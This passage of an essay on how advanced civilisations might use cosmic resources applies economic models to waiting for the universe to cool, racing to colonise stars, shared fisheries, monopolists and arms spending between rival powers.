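| Greedy: run at 3 K, then after every 1% fall in temperature | 94.4 |
| Run at 3 K, then once more at 0.03 K | 188.8 |
| Patient: run once, at 0.03 K | 9,989.8 |

The patient owner erases about 106 times as many bits. After the first run, the greedy owner's store is at 3 kelvin and has lost 99% of its heat. The next 460 or so runs add only about 0.02 between them, because the work from each run is proportional to (ΔT)², where ΔT is the fall in temperature before it. Halving the interval between runs doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, which halves the total. An owner who spends continuously therefore gets nothing after the first run.

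Now suppose the store began as two equal halves, one at 450 kelvin and the other at 150. Letting them reach 300 kelvin through a bit-erasing engine gives 0.14 units of erasures at any date, without using the sky. An owner who makes these erasures early and then waits can still make 9,989.8 units later, compared with 9,989.9 for one who saves everything. The critics are therefore right that this owner has no reason to sit idle, but nearly all the computing in this example still happens after the wait. Less uniform stores, with hot stars beside cold dust, allow more erasures early, and how many more determines whether a civilisation would look busy or dormant.

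Another reason to start early is that computing at a finite speed wastes some negentropy through a kind of friction, and the waste per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson infers that aliens might well run their computers slowly but should then start as soon as possible. He adds that they would need to stay substantially active to watch for attacks.

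Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly. Their own model treats the background as an unlimited heat sink. The real background has a finite number of photon modes within reach, and they grant that this could undermine both their argument and Sandberg's. Ord notes the disagreement without settling it. Gurses accepts the critics' point that entropy can go into a stock of low-entropy matter as well as into heat. Gurses calculates that, by either route, a civilisation confined to one causally connected region can perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations. This limit would not affect Sandberg and colleagues' most extreme figure for a supercluster, which is 10¹¹⁵.

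An owner who doesn't want to wait might also find somewhere cold to dump heat today. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the largest black holes are far colder than the background radiation. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, which in principle offers a gain of more than 10¹⁶ times without waiting.

### Claim early, whatever the spending date

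Both sides of this dispute expect a mature civilisation to claim early whatever it can reach. Aestivators must take their territory before they sleep, and Sandberg and colleagues expect them to leave automatic guards to stop invaders, young civilisations and their own impatient factions from using the resources. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling sky as another reason to take control of matter, including matter that has already run down, because it can help keep entropy and heat from escaping.

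A star left to burn is a loss on either view, since its light carries free energy away into space. The size of the loss depends on what else the owner could have done with the star. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. Ord points out that dropping matter into a black hole through a disc of infalling gas turns 5.7% of its mass into light, over 80 times as much. An owner who can do that loses little by letting the stars shine. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass, so an owner who has nothing better than fusion loses roughly a tenth of the energy the star could have provided. Enclosing or dismantling the star to prevent this is worthwhile only if it saves more resources than it uses.

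An owner who wants a large store in one place must spend some resources early, hauling mass there before the expansion of the universe carries clusters of galaxies out of one another's reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that colonists travelling at close to the speed of light could, at best, send home about 2,700 times the mass of their original supercluster, using up more than 92% of the mass they reached. If their engines couldn't run on dark matter and thin gas, they could send home only about a hundredth as much.

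### Hotelling's rule

Harold Hotelling published economists' standard rule for spending a fixed stock over time in 1931, with mines in mind. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore today and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground. The owner should wait if the profit on a tonne, after the cost of extraction, is likely to grow faster than money at interest, and sell if it is likely to grow more slowly. Owners will sell some now and keep some for later only if the profit per tonne rises at the rate of interest.

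The rule is the resource balance principle again, with dates taking the place of uses. Suppose a civilisation has R joules, spends xₜ of them in year t, and gets value V(xₜ) from doing so. It also discounts the future at a rate ρ, which means that value one year away counts for 1/(1 + ρ) as much as value now. The best schedule satisfies

V′(xₜ) = λ(1 + ρ)ᵗ

in every year in which it spends something. The marginal value of a joule has to rise at the rate ρ, and where returns diminish, this means spending a little less each year. If V is the logarithm of xₜ, for example, spending falls at the rate ρ as well. At 3% a year, the owner has 5% of the stock left after a century. At 0.1%, it has 90% left.

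Mineral prices have often departed from the rule, partly because people kept finding new deposits and cheaper ways to extract them. A mature civilisation would have fewer such surprises.

A cooling universe changes the schedule by making each stored joule more productive. Suppose that the owner simply counts erasures and values them all equally, and that they have to be paid for by sending heat into the sky. If the number of erasures per joule grows at a rate g, a joule spent in year t is worth

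e^((g − ρ)t)

times as much as a joule spent now. There is then no reason to spread the spending out. If ρ is below g, the owner should save everything until the cooling stops, and if ρ is above g, it should spend as fast as it usefully can. In the long run, Ord notes, cosmic distances will double every 12 billion years, which makes g about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. A discount rate of one part in ten billion per year is already too high for aestivation.

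Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect very low discount rates. A civilisation that can hibernate, or slow down its own thinking, will experience a shorter wait. It may also have little left to learn from the present era, and so lose little by sleeping. Civilisations that discount heavily may never start projects on this scale, which would leave the patient ones in control of most resources. Some philosophers also hold that it makes sense to discount commodities but not well-being.

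These are good answers to impatience, but an owner can also discount the future because the store might not survive, and sleeping through the wait doesn't remove that risk. With a constant one-in-a-billion chance each year of losing everything, the chance of still having the store after 1.4 trillion years is about one in 10⁶⁰⁸, which is far too small for a 10³⁰-fold gain to make up for. To break even, the annual risk would have to be no more than about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a system which keeps adding backup copies, even very slowly, can have a real chance of lasting for ever. Backups help against accidents that destroy copies one at a time, but much less against a war, or a change of mind that spreads to every copy.

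The gain also depends on what the owner wants to maximise. An owner who cares about the total amount of computation, whenever it happens, has a strong reason to wait, but one who wants a society to flourish in every era may not. Suppose the value of each year is the logarithm of the computation done in it. Cooling lets each joule do more computation, but this adds the same amount to a year's value however many joules the owner spends that year, so the best schedule is the same as in a universe that never cooled. With no discounting and a fixed deadline, that owner would spread its energy evenly over the available years.

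### What it costs to set out late

Saving energy doesn't keep distant galaxies within reach. Ord defines the affectable universe as the region that a light signal sent now could eventually reach. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. With the expansion of space factored out, the radius shrinks by about one light year per year, which puts roughly three more galaxies permanently out of reach each year.

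| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

The last row leaves only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together. Ord finds much the same proportions for any travel speed from 2% to 100% of light speed, although travellers at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those at light speed.

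Three galaxies a year is a huge loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in five billion of the total, so Ord sees little reason to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what people eventually build by more than one part in five billion. Such improvements could justify delays of millions of years. The annual loss is still about three times the annual gain from a cooling sky, so an owner who plans to wait for the sky to cool should send its ships out first and wait after they arrive.

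All these dates are based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it thinned out fast enough for the acceleration to end, a civilisation would face no fixed limit on how many galaxies it could reach, and would lose much less by waiting. If dark energy grew denser instead, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and any owner of a reserve would have to use it before then.

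## What many rival claimants would use up

Any plan to save energy depends on nobody else using it first. A crew fishing an unregulated sea can't count on such restraint, because another boat may catch the fish it spares. The crew then gives up the whole of that catch and gets little of the benefit. Rivalry therefore pushes people to take resources early, and often to put more into getting them than the extra resources are worth.

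### A fishery open to everyone

The Canadian economist Howard Scott Gordon came across the problem in 1951, while surveying the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Lobster traps and fishermen had multiplied, but landings hadn't risen in years, as Parent, Mouysset and colleagues recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (2024). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced such waste to open access. Economists call the surplus that a resource yields above the cost of getting it "rent". Gordon argued that the sea yields no rent, because newcomers keep arriving until the surplus is gone.

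In the standard version of the model, which Lindroos sets out in *One-player game*, the catch that a fishery can sustain each year is

h = qEK(1 − qE/R)

where E is the fishing effort, q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches, K is the stock the sea would hold if nobody fished, and R is the rate at which a small stock grows. Let us choose numbers so that n boats each catch 100 − n tonnes a year and leave the stock at (100 − n)% of its unfished size. Suppose also that a boat costs as much to run for a year as 20 tonnes of fish will fetch. Measured in tonnes of fish, the results are:

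| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 | 60% |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 20% |

A single owner would run 40 boats, which gives the largest surplus. Suppose instead that anyone may fish, and a forty-first boat arrives. It catches 59 tonnes and makes a profit of 39. But each of the other boats now catches a tonne less, so the fleet lands only 19 tonnes more, at an extra cost of 20. The new boat's owner has no reason to count the other boats' losses. More boats follow until there are 80, which together land a third less fish than the single owner's 40 and earn nothing beyond their costs.

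Better technology makes this worse. If the cost of running a boat falls to 5 tonnes, a single owner could earn a surplus of about 2,256 tonnes. Under open access, the fleet grows to 95 boats, which catch 475 tonnes, spend 475 tonnes, and leave only 5% of the stock. A mature civilisation with very low extraction costs and no way of excluding anyone would leave almost nothing in the sea and earn no surplus.

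Karpoff (2021) attributes the problem to use rights that exclude nobody, because these rights reward people for spending resources to capture the rent. The number of users matters less. Eighty crews would do no damage if somebody could keep half of them in port. Gordon thought his theory also applied to petroleum, hunting and trapping, and it may apply to stars that nobody has reached yet.

### Racing for the stars

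Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to settle space in which nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system. Colonists send out "seeds" that carry everything needed to build a new colony from local materials. The seeds fly to "oases", places such as stars where resources are plentiful, and each oasis goes to whoever lands first. A colony grows there until it launches seeds of its own.

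The expected number of new colonies that each colony founds, if the oases ahead are empty, is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is the resources the colony has built up after s years, minus the fixed amount needed for a launching facility. C is the amount needed to launch one more seed, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive the trip. If each generation moves x light years outward and takes T years from landing to landing, the lineage advances at a speed of x/T. The maximum sustainable speed is the highest x/T at which G is at least 1.

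Suppose that G is above 1 at the front, so that on average more than one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony. Some of the colonists' descendants could then fly a little further, or leave a little sooner, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, leaving the others behind the front. This can continue until G equals 1. Through this selection effect, the strategies that spread fastest are the ones found at the front later, whatever most colonists wanted.

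For example, suppose that a colony can launch 1,024 seeds after a century of growth. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail in every ten light years. A cautious lineage flies 50 light years at a time, so 32 seeds from each colony survive and the lineage advances at a quarter of light speed. A reckless lineage flies 100 light years at a time, so only one seed from each colony survives, but the lineage advances at a third of light speed. After 12,000 years, the reckless lineage is 4,000 light years out and the cautious one is 3,000. The cautious lineage may have far more colonies, but it keeps falling further behind the front.

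At these odds, tougher seeds are very valuable. Hanson calculates that, if the risk per light year is constant, a trillion plain seeds are worth no more at the front than a million seeds that get twice as far. So colonists would use up to a million times as many resources to make each tougher seed.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson described what life might be like near the front of such a wave in a million years' time. The description rests on these assumptions:

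- Nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens are close enough to get in the way.
- Technology has almost stopped improving, and everyone has much the same technology.
- At least one key resource is concentrated in oases with near-empty space between them. Each oasis has a limited amount that colonists can use quickly, and there is little to gain from developing neighbouring oases together.
- Growing a colony and launching seeds uses up resources that nobody can quickly reuse.
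- Travel is neither too hard nor too easy. Seeds can cross several light years, but none can reliably cross a million in one quick trip, so colonists have to stop and rebuild along the way.
- Defence is cheap. Capturing even a moderately developed oasis costs more than it gains, though destroying one from a distance might be affordable.
- Coordination is weak. Colonists with a wide enough range of aims get away before anyone can restrain them, and their descendants keep those aims for many generations.

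Hanson gave "at least a 5 percent chance" that these assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He presented the model partly as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast of most of the future.

### Using everything and leaving most of it

The reckless lineage wastes nothing by its own standards, because every seed improves the chance that one will survive. But 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds are lost, and the survivor founds a colony that does the same again. A colony can use all its capital this way without improving anyone's life or adding to the number of colonies at the front.

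The race also leaves a great deal untouched. Colonists who want to keep up need a minimum rate of growth, so they skip resources that take too long to develop. In Hanson's model, some oases also remain empty, because seeds eventually have too small a chance of finding an unclaimed one. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly unharmed. The resources left behind might include most starlight and most of the mass of stars, if collecting them takes too long to produce an acceptable return.

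This is nearly the opposite of the zero-spare claim. Rivalry makes the colonists use everything that helps them move faster and gives them a reason to ignore the rest. They put less and less value on anything that falls behind the colonisation wave, including a reserve of fuel, but they will wait any length of time for investments whose returns keep up with it.

A slower wave could later use what the first one left. Hanson notes that if it set out from the same place at much less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. But it could strip many of the slow resources there, and a still slower wave could follow it. How far Hanson's model differs from the zero-spare claim therefore depends partly on how many waves there are and how long an observer waits.

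### What extra speed costs

Hanson's model doesn't say what share of all resources a race would burn. That depends on how much of an advantage a racer can buy by spending more, and the most obvious thing to buy is speed. The kinetic energy of one kilogram moving at speed v is

(γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. This gives:

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy per kilogram | Delay behind a light signal over 1,000 light years |
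|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 111 years |
| 0.99 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 10 years |
| 0.999 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 1 year |

A probe travelling at 0.99 of light speed needs 4.7 times as much energy as one at 0.9 and is 10% faster. Reaching 0.999 takes 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 0.99 and adds less than 1% to the speed. According to *Space races*, a racer who spent everything on a single probe would reach a speed of c√(1 − (m/R)²), where m is the probe's mass and R is the racer's whole budget, expressed as a mass. With a budget a thousand times the probe's mass, the probe would be within one part in two million of light speed, so no larger budget could make it noticeably faster.

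These energies are small for anyone who controls a star. In less than two millionths of a second, the Sun gives off enough energy to bring a one-tonne probe to 0.99 of light speed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) puts the energy of a small probe at a tenth of light speed at around 10¹⁵ joules, which even a civilisation limited to one planet's energy budget could supply in less than a second. *Eternity in six hours* calculates that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising the entire universe. Its plan uses fixed launchers because rockets that carry all their own fuel are so inefficient.

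Carrying the fuel to stop a probe can take far more energy than launching the probe itself. *Space races* gives a formula for the launch mass of a probe that brakes with its own rocket. For a fusion rocket, this works out at about 240,000 kilograms per kilogram of payload at 0.9 of light speed, and about 4.6 billion at 0.99. Launching a one-tonne payload with that much fuel would take about 0.07 seconds of the Sun's output at the lower speed and nearly two hours of it at the higher. A probe with better brakes, such as a magnetic sail that drags against thin gas, would avoid most of this energy use.

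### How much of the prize would a race burn?

In an online exchange in 2026, participants who had thought about Hanson's model disagreed over what follows from these figures. One side held that a civilisation could send out a vast number of probes at near top speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so using more would achieve very little. The other side replied that a civilisation in a race could spend the extra on more ships, including warships, and offered a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of their combined spending. Each player's best response is to spend a quarter of a galaxy, so together they use up half a galaxy to divide one that they could have split without spending anything.

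Economists have a more general version of this contest. If n equal rivals compete, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power r, the total they spend is

r(n − 1)/n

of the value of the prize, provided r is no more than about 1. With r equal to 1, two rivals burn half the prize and ten burn 90%, which is close to the complete loss in Gordon's fishery. With r equal to 0.01, even a thousand rivals burn less than 1%. The dispute is largely about the size of r.

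How much a rival gains from extra speed depends on where the rivals start. Suppose two of them set out from opposite ends of a line of stars, one at 0.99 of light speed and the other at 0.999. They meet almost in the middle, and the faster one gets 50.2% of the stars, so it gains almost nothing from the extra energy it used. If they set out from the same place in the same direction, the faster one can reach every star first. Hanson's frontier is a race of this second kind, so small differences in speed matter a lot there.

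Time also limits how much the racers can burn. One participant in the exchange pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of all resources. The Sun's output over 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy, is about seven billionths of the energy in its mass. Racers could burn far more if they had a quick way to turn a star's mass into energy, such as feeding it to small black holes, and if they had to stop often enough to use the method.

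The same participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy, but had lowered the probability to about 30%. A settler who can reach any star in one or two hops goes through only one or two generations, so selection has little time to work. *What are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours* reports that two probes per target would be enough at 50% or 80% of light speed, which implies far smaller losses than one survivor in a thousand. It also warns that denser matter between the stars might rule out launching directly from the Sun to other galaxies. Journeys between galaxies would probably need more stops, so Hanson's argument is stronger there.

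### Settlers who want something besides speed

Even a race that used up few resources could end badly if the winners cared only about racing. In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to this worry by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would get almost as much territory as the Locusts, because they could expand in the same way and start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could.

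The Eudaimonians' seeds would need to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A seed already has to carry a lot of technical and astronomical information, so these instructions might add only a billionth to its data and slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than random differences in the spacing of stars.

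Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of space limits the race to the 16.5 billion light years that Ord calculated. A lineage that loses one part in a trillion would need 100 trillion light years to fall 100 light years behind, while one that loses 1% would fall that far behind in 10,000 light years. Shulman's reply therefore works for values that settlers can put aside until the race is over, but not for a rule they have to follow on the way, such as never dismantling an inhabited planet, if breaking it would make their ships noticeably faster.

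Several of Hanson's assumptions support Shulman's argument. If technology has stalled, nobody behind the Eudaimonians can build better ships and overtake them. If defence takes few resources, they can stop racing and still keep what they have taken. Hanson's argument also requires aims to stay stable for many generations, since otherwise selection could not favour any of them. Shulman thought this stability would be easier for machines than for animals, because a digital system can compare copies and correct errors. Such accurate copying would also mean that fewer new Locusts arose among the Eudaimonians' own descendants.

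The reply is less reassuring about waste. While the race lasts, the Eudaimonians have to burn nearly as much as the Locusts do for speed, and Locusts who value the race for its own sake have no reason to agree to a truce. Shulman expected the burning to decline as the reachable universe filled up, because fewer places would be left to win. The Eudaimonians could then spend what remained of their share on happiness, or leave it unused.

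### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front. In his 1998 paper, Hanson expected few colonists there, all desperate to catch up. By 2008, he had noticed that a lineage could stay competitive while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources behind with colonists who gave up the race. A few such colonists at every occupied oasis would make the whole region "lively and full", and colonists at even a few scattered oases could eventually resettle the rest.

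These colonists would be hard to dislodge. Moravec expected neighbours to eat any civilisation that fell behind, but on Hanson's assumptions the neighbours would use more resources in the invasion than they gained. The first people to settle down could then hold their oasis indefinitely. They could rebuild it, store its energy for a trillion years, or keep it as a park. Selection at the front works only weakly against such choices, so Hanson thought they might be fairly arbitrary. If attack took fewer resources than defence, owners would have to use much more of their territory to make weapons.

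Even if an owner's borders are secure, its own population may grow until there is nothing to spare. If a person needs 100 watts, the Sun could support about 4 × 10²⁴ people. Eight billion people would reach that number in about 3,400 years if they increased by 1% a year. Emigration couldn't keep up for long. As Vallstrom (2024) notes in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, colonisation can't stay exponential, because each colonist takes up space. After 10,000 years, even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could increase its territory by only about 0.03% a year. A population that kept growing faster than its territory would eventually be reduced to subsistence, the level at which people can only just replace themselves. Dyson expected this Malthusian pressure to drive civilisations to capture their stars' light.

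Populations might not keep growing. Vallstrom points out that animal species generally don't reproduce as fast as they can, and that human birth rates are falling. Selection could reverse that fall in the long run, since people who inherit a desire for large families leave more descendants. But how far the poverty caused by population growth spreads depends on who owns the resources.

Suppose two families each own half of a star's output. One stays the same size, while the other grows by 1% a year. After a thousand years, the growing family has about 21,000 times as many members, and each has one 21,000th as much energy as before. Nearly everyone is far poorer, but half the energy still belongs to a family that may have no use for most of it. The larger family has no more energy to fight with than it had at the start, so a defence that takes little energy may still protect the smaller one.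 If both live under a government that decides by vote or taxes idle wealth, the larger family can get the energy without a fight.

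## What changes with one owner or a few

Hanson's colonists burn their resources because nobody can stop the others from pulling ahead. If one or a few large agents own nearly everything, they may face no such competition, and would then use every atom only if they wanted to.

### How rivalry could end

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although nobody had decided that people should be.

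Assadi gives three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage to those who adopt them but that people would regret in the long run.
- Separate powers could coordinate well enough to hold one another to the same bans.
- Defence could be so much stronger than attack that each owner can safely ignore its competitors.

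If competition decides the outcome whenever all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who puts each of them at 70% has to accept a probability of at least 34%. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures. The formula is there to show how confident a person must be about at least one condition before dismissing the possibility.

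Bostrom made the case for something like the first condition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that minds able to copy themselves might evolve until they did nothing but work, or were no longer even conscious, because play and consciousness brought no advantage. He thought only a singleton could steer evolution away from such outcomes, by changing which traits gave an advantage. In his note on singletons, he judged it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to nation states, and to technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection. He also thought a singleton, once formed, might last forever.

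Assadi is more doubtful. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did so for a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a small part of the future. Rivalry would also return whenever civilisations from different planets met, a point Assadi credits to Lukas Finnveden.

Strong defence solves less of the problem than the other two conditions do. It protects what an owner already holds, as it did for hunter-gatherers on remote islands before farmers could cross the sea. But it doesn't stop a race for unclaimed stars, which happens in Hanson's model even though the model assumes that defence takes few resources. The racers need a government or a treaty to stop the race.

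### The fish war

In *The Great Fish War* (1980), Levhari and Mirman modelled two countries that fish the same sea, each allowing for what the other will do. In *Fish Wars* (2008), Denisova and Garnaev extended the model to more participants.

Let y be the stock at the start of the year and Q the total catch. The next year's stock is (y − Q)ᵃ, measured so that an unfished sea holds 1. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and a lower a means faster regrowth. A user who catches q gets a value of ln q that year, and value one year away counts for b times as much as value now. Each user then does best by choosing the q at which

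1/q = [ab/(1 − ab)] / (y − Q)

The left side is the value of catching one more unit of fish. The right side is the value, to the same user, of leaving it in the sea, after allowing for the share that the others will catch later. If ab is 0.95, each user's catch comes to one nineteenth of whatever everyone leaves behind. One user therefore leaves 19 parts in 20, two leave 19 in 21, and ten leave 19 in 29. For n users,

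share left to regrow = ab / (n − (n − 1)ab)

The long-run figures here assume that a is 0.96, which makes b about 0.99:

| Users | Share left each year | Long-run stock, as a share of the unfished stock | Long-run total catch, if one owner's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 29% | 100 |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 59 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.004% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 16% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

In any one year, two users are nearly as careful as a single owner, but the small difference compounds. In the long run they keep less than a third as much stock and catch a good deal less from it.

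The single owner spares the fish because they breed, but fuel does not replenish itself. *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) covers this case by setting a to 1, so that whatever the users leave carries over unchanged. The formula still holds, and with b at 0.95 it gives the same yearly shares, but the single owner now saves fuel only to use it later. Half of the fuel is gone after about 14 years with one owner, after about 7 with two, and during the second year with ten. However many users there are, none of them plans to leave any fuel unburned forever.

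In the fuel case, if b is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, n users leave a share of 1/(1 + nρ) of the store each year. So they run down a common store as fast as a single owner with a discount rate n times as high. This may hardly matter for very patient users. At a discount rate of one part in ten billion a year, one owner would take about 7 billion years to use half the store, and ten users would take about 700 million.

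All of this applies only to what the users hold in common. Two powers that split the fuel and can guard their halves will each behave like a single owner, so the overuse in the fish war arises only if they fail to agree on a border or to defend it. Some borders would be hard to keep, because stars closer to the centre of the galaxy orbit it in less time than those further out. A line drawn through the disc would soon have some of each power's stars on the wrong side, so the powers would have to divide up the stars rather than the space.

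Masoudi and Santugini find that a country sharing a stock with a rival takes more now if it expects the rival's demand to grow, because less will be left later. If the two countries managed the stock jointly, the same forecast would lead both to take less now and leave more for when demand rises.

Sole ownership doesn't always protect even a living stock. The logarithm in the original model makes an empty sea infinitely bad, so nobody ever takes the last fish. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) instead values an empty sea at zero and adds a yearly risk that the stock collapses for good, which rises as the stock shrinks. If the fish grow slowly enough, and especially if the owners discount the future heavily, even owners acting together do best to catch everything at once. A singleton that feared losing its reserves could spend them early for the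 same reason, even without rivals.

### Monopolists and conservation

Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend. A monopolist in an ordinary market sells less than competing firms would, to keep the price up. If someone who owned all the oil did the same, the oil left unsold this year could still be sold next year.

Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* that a monopolist may extract a resource at the same rate as competing owners. Suppose that extraction is free and that buyers always respond to a 1% rise in price by buying 2% less. Competing owners will divide their sales between this year and next so that the price rises at the rate of interest, as Hotelling's rule requires. A monopolist will instead make the extra revenue from one more barrel rise at that rate. This revenue is less than the price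 because selling another barrel lowers the price of all the others. With these buyers, it is half the price in both years, so the price also rises at the rate of interest. With 221 barrels and 10% interest, either a monopolist or competing owners would sell 121 barrels this year and 100 next year.

The result changes if extraction costs money, say c a barrel. Competing owners want p − c to rise at the rate of interest, where p is the price, while the monopolist wants p/2 − c to do so. The monopolist therefore acts as if extraction cost twice as much as it does, and has more reason to delay it. A monopolist also extracts more slowly than competing owners if buyers will become more sensitive to price, perhaps because substitutes are coming. If buyers will become less sensitive, a monopolist would like to sell faster than competing owners would, though speculators who can store the oil cheaply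 may prevent it. In Stiglitz's analysis, monopolists and competing owners both eventually exhaust the stock, so the monopolist, Solow's friend of conservation, at most delays exhaustion.

Sunlight is more like an ordinary good, because an owner can't leave this year's light uncollected and sell it later. Suppose the light costs nothing to collect and demand falls in a straight line from 100 units at a price of zero to none at a price of 100. A monopolist would sell 50 units at a price of 50 and leave the rest permanently unused.

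But that monopolist sells to customers, whereas an owner who burns its own fuel, or runs its computers on its own starlight, has no selling price to keep up. Using one more joule doesn't reduce the value of the other joules to anyone else, and the owner gets their full value. It should therefore follow the resource balance principle, taking everything that yields a net gain and spreading its use over time as its own goals require.

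Owners can also compete for a stock without competing for customers. *The Effects of Market Structure on Industry Growth* (Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2005) compares one monopolist with two that draw on the same stock but sell to separate groups of customers. The two together take more, and the stock grows more slowly. Self-sufficient powers would compete only for the stock. Merging would remove this reason to use it quickly, but would not give them a monopolist's reason to hold back.

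Prices would matter again if a few large owners traded with smaller ones. Stiglitz found that where one owner holds much of the oil and many small owners hold the rest, the small owners may sell all of theirs first while the large one waits. An observer at that stage would see a huge untouched reserve, even though the large owner planned to sell all of it later.

### Slack in sheltered organisations

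An owner with no rivals might also leave resources unused through carelessness. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), the economist Harvey Leibenstein argued that firms seldom get as much as they could out of their workers and materials, and that they get less when nothing puts pressure on them. He called the shortfall X-inefficiency. One of his examples was a pair of identical oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. Then the weaker refinery got new managers and began to improve quickly with the same workforce.

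Later research supports the link with competition. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored 732 manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and also where family firms had passed to the eldest son. James Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied the iron ore mines of the United States and Canada, which had faced little outside competition for decades. After Brazilian ore began to threaten their market in the early 1980s, output per worker roughly doubled within a few years, largely because the mines changed their working practices.

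George Stigler objected to Leibenstein's idea in 1976. He argued that a worker who takes it easy is producing leisure, and that economists shouldn't call this waste just because it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. So whether idleness is waste depends on whose goals we count. If a civilisation's members own it and like an easy life, their idle hours serve the owners' goals. But if managers idle at the owners' expense, the resources they waste are active but still spare, because the owners' plans would go no worse without those resources.

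An agent that can copy or redesign itself might not have the same fault. Much human slack comes from workers who don't share the owner's goals, find effort unpleasant, or have never seen the job done better. Copies of a single mind could share goals and enjoy the work, and when one found a better method, the rest could install it. A singleton could also create competition internally by running a thousand versions of a factory and copying the best. Bostrom suggests that it might use evolutionary algorithms for this, and he warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy. Some would be, though, and a world republic run by humans would keep all the human reasons for slack.

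A mistake shared by every copy is harder to deal with, because comparing the copies won't reveal it. A badly run country may lose ground or people to its neighbours, or learn from them. Bostrom points out that a singleton has none of these safeguards, although a good one might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

Even so, slack is more likely to delay the use of resources than to prevent it. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that sets out ten million years late loses only 0.2% of the galaxies within reach. An owner would have to stay careless for billions of years to leave a large part of the universe unused.

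### Arms and buffer zones

Two or three powers that distrust each other are in a very different position from a singleton, even if they never fight. Suppose that n equal powers each divide their resources between weapons and everything else. If they fight, or settle matters under the threat of fighting, each gets a share of everything else in proportion to its weapons raised to the power r. Economists of conflict, notably Jack Hirshleifer, have studied models of this kind. In equilibrium, each power puts

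r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1))

of its resources into weapons. With r equal to 1, two powers spend half of all they have and three spend two-thirds. With r equal to 0.01, which we can think of as a world where outspending a neighbour gains very little, they spend about 1% and 2%.

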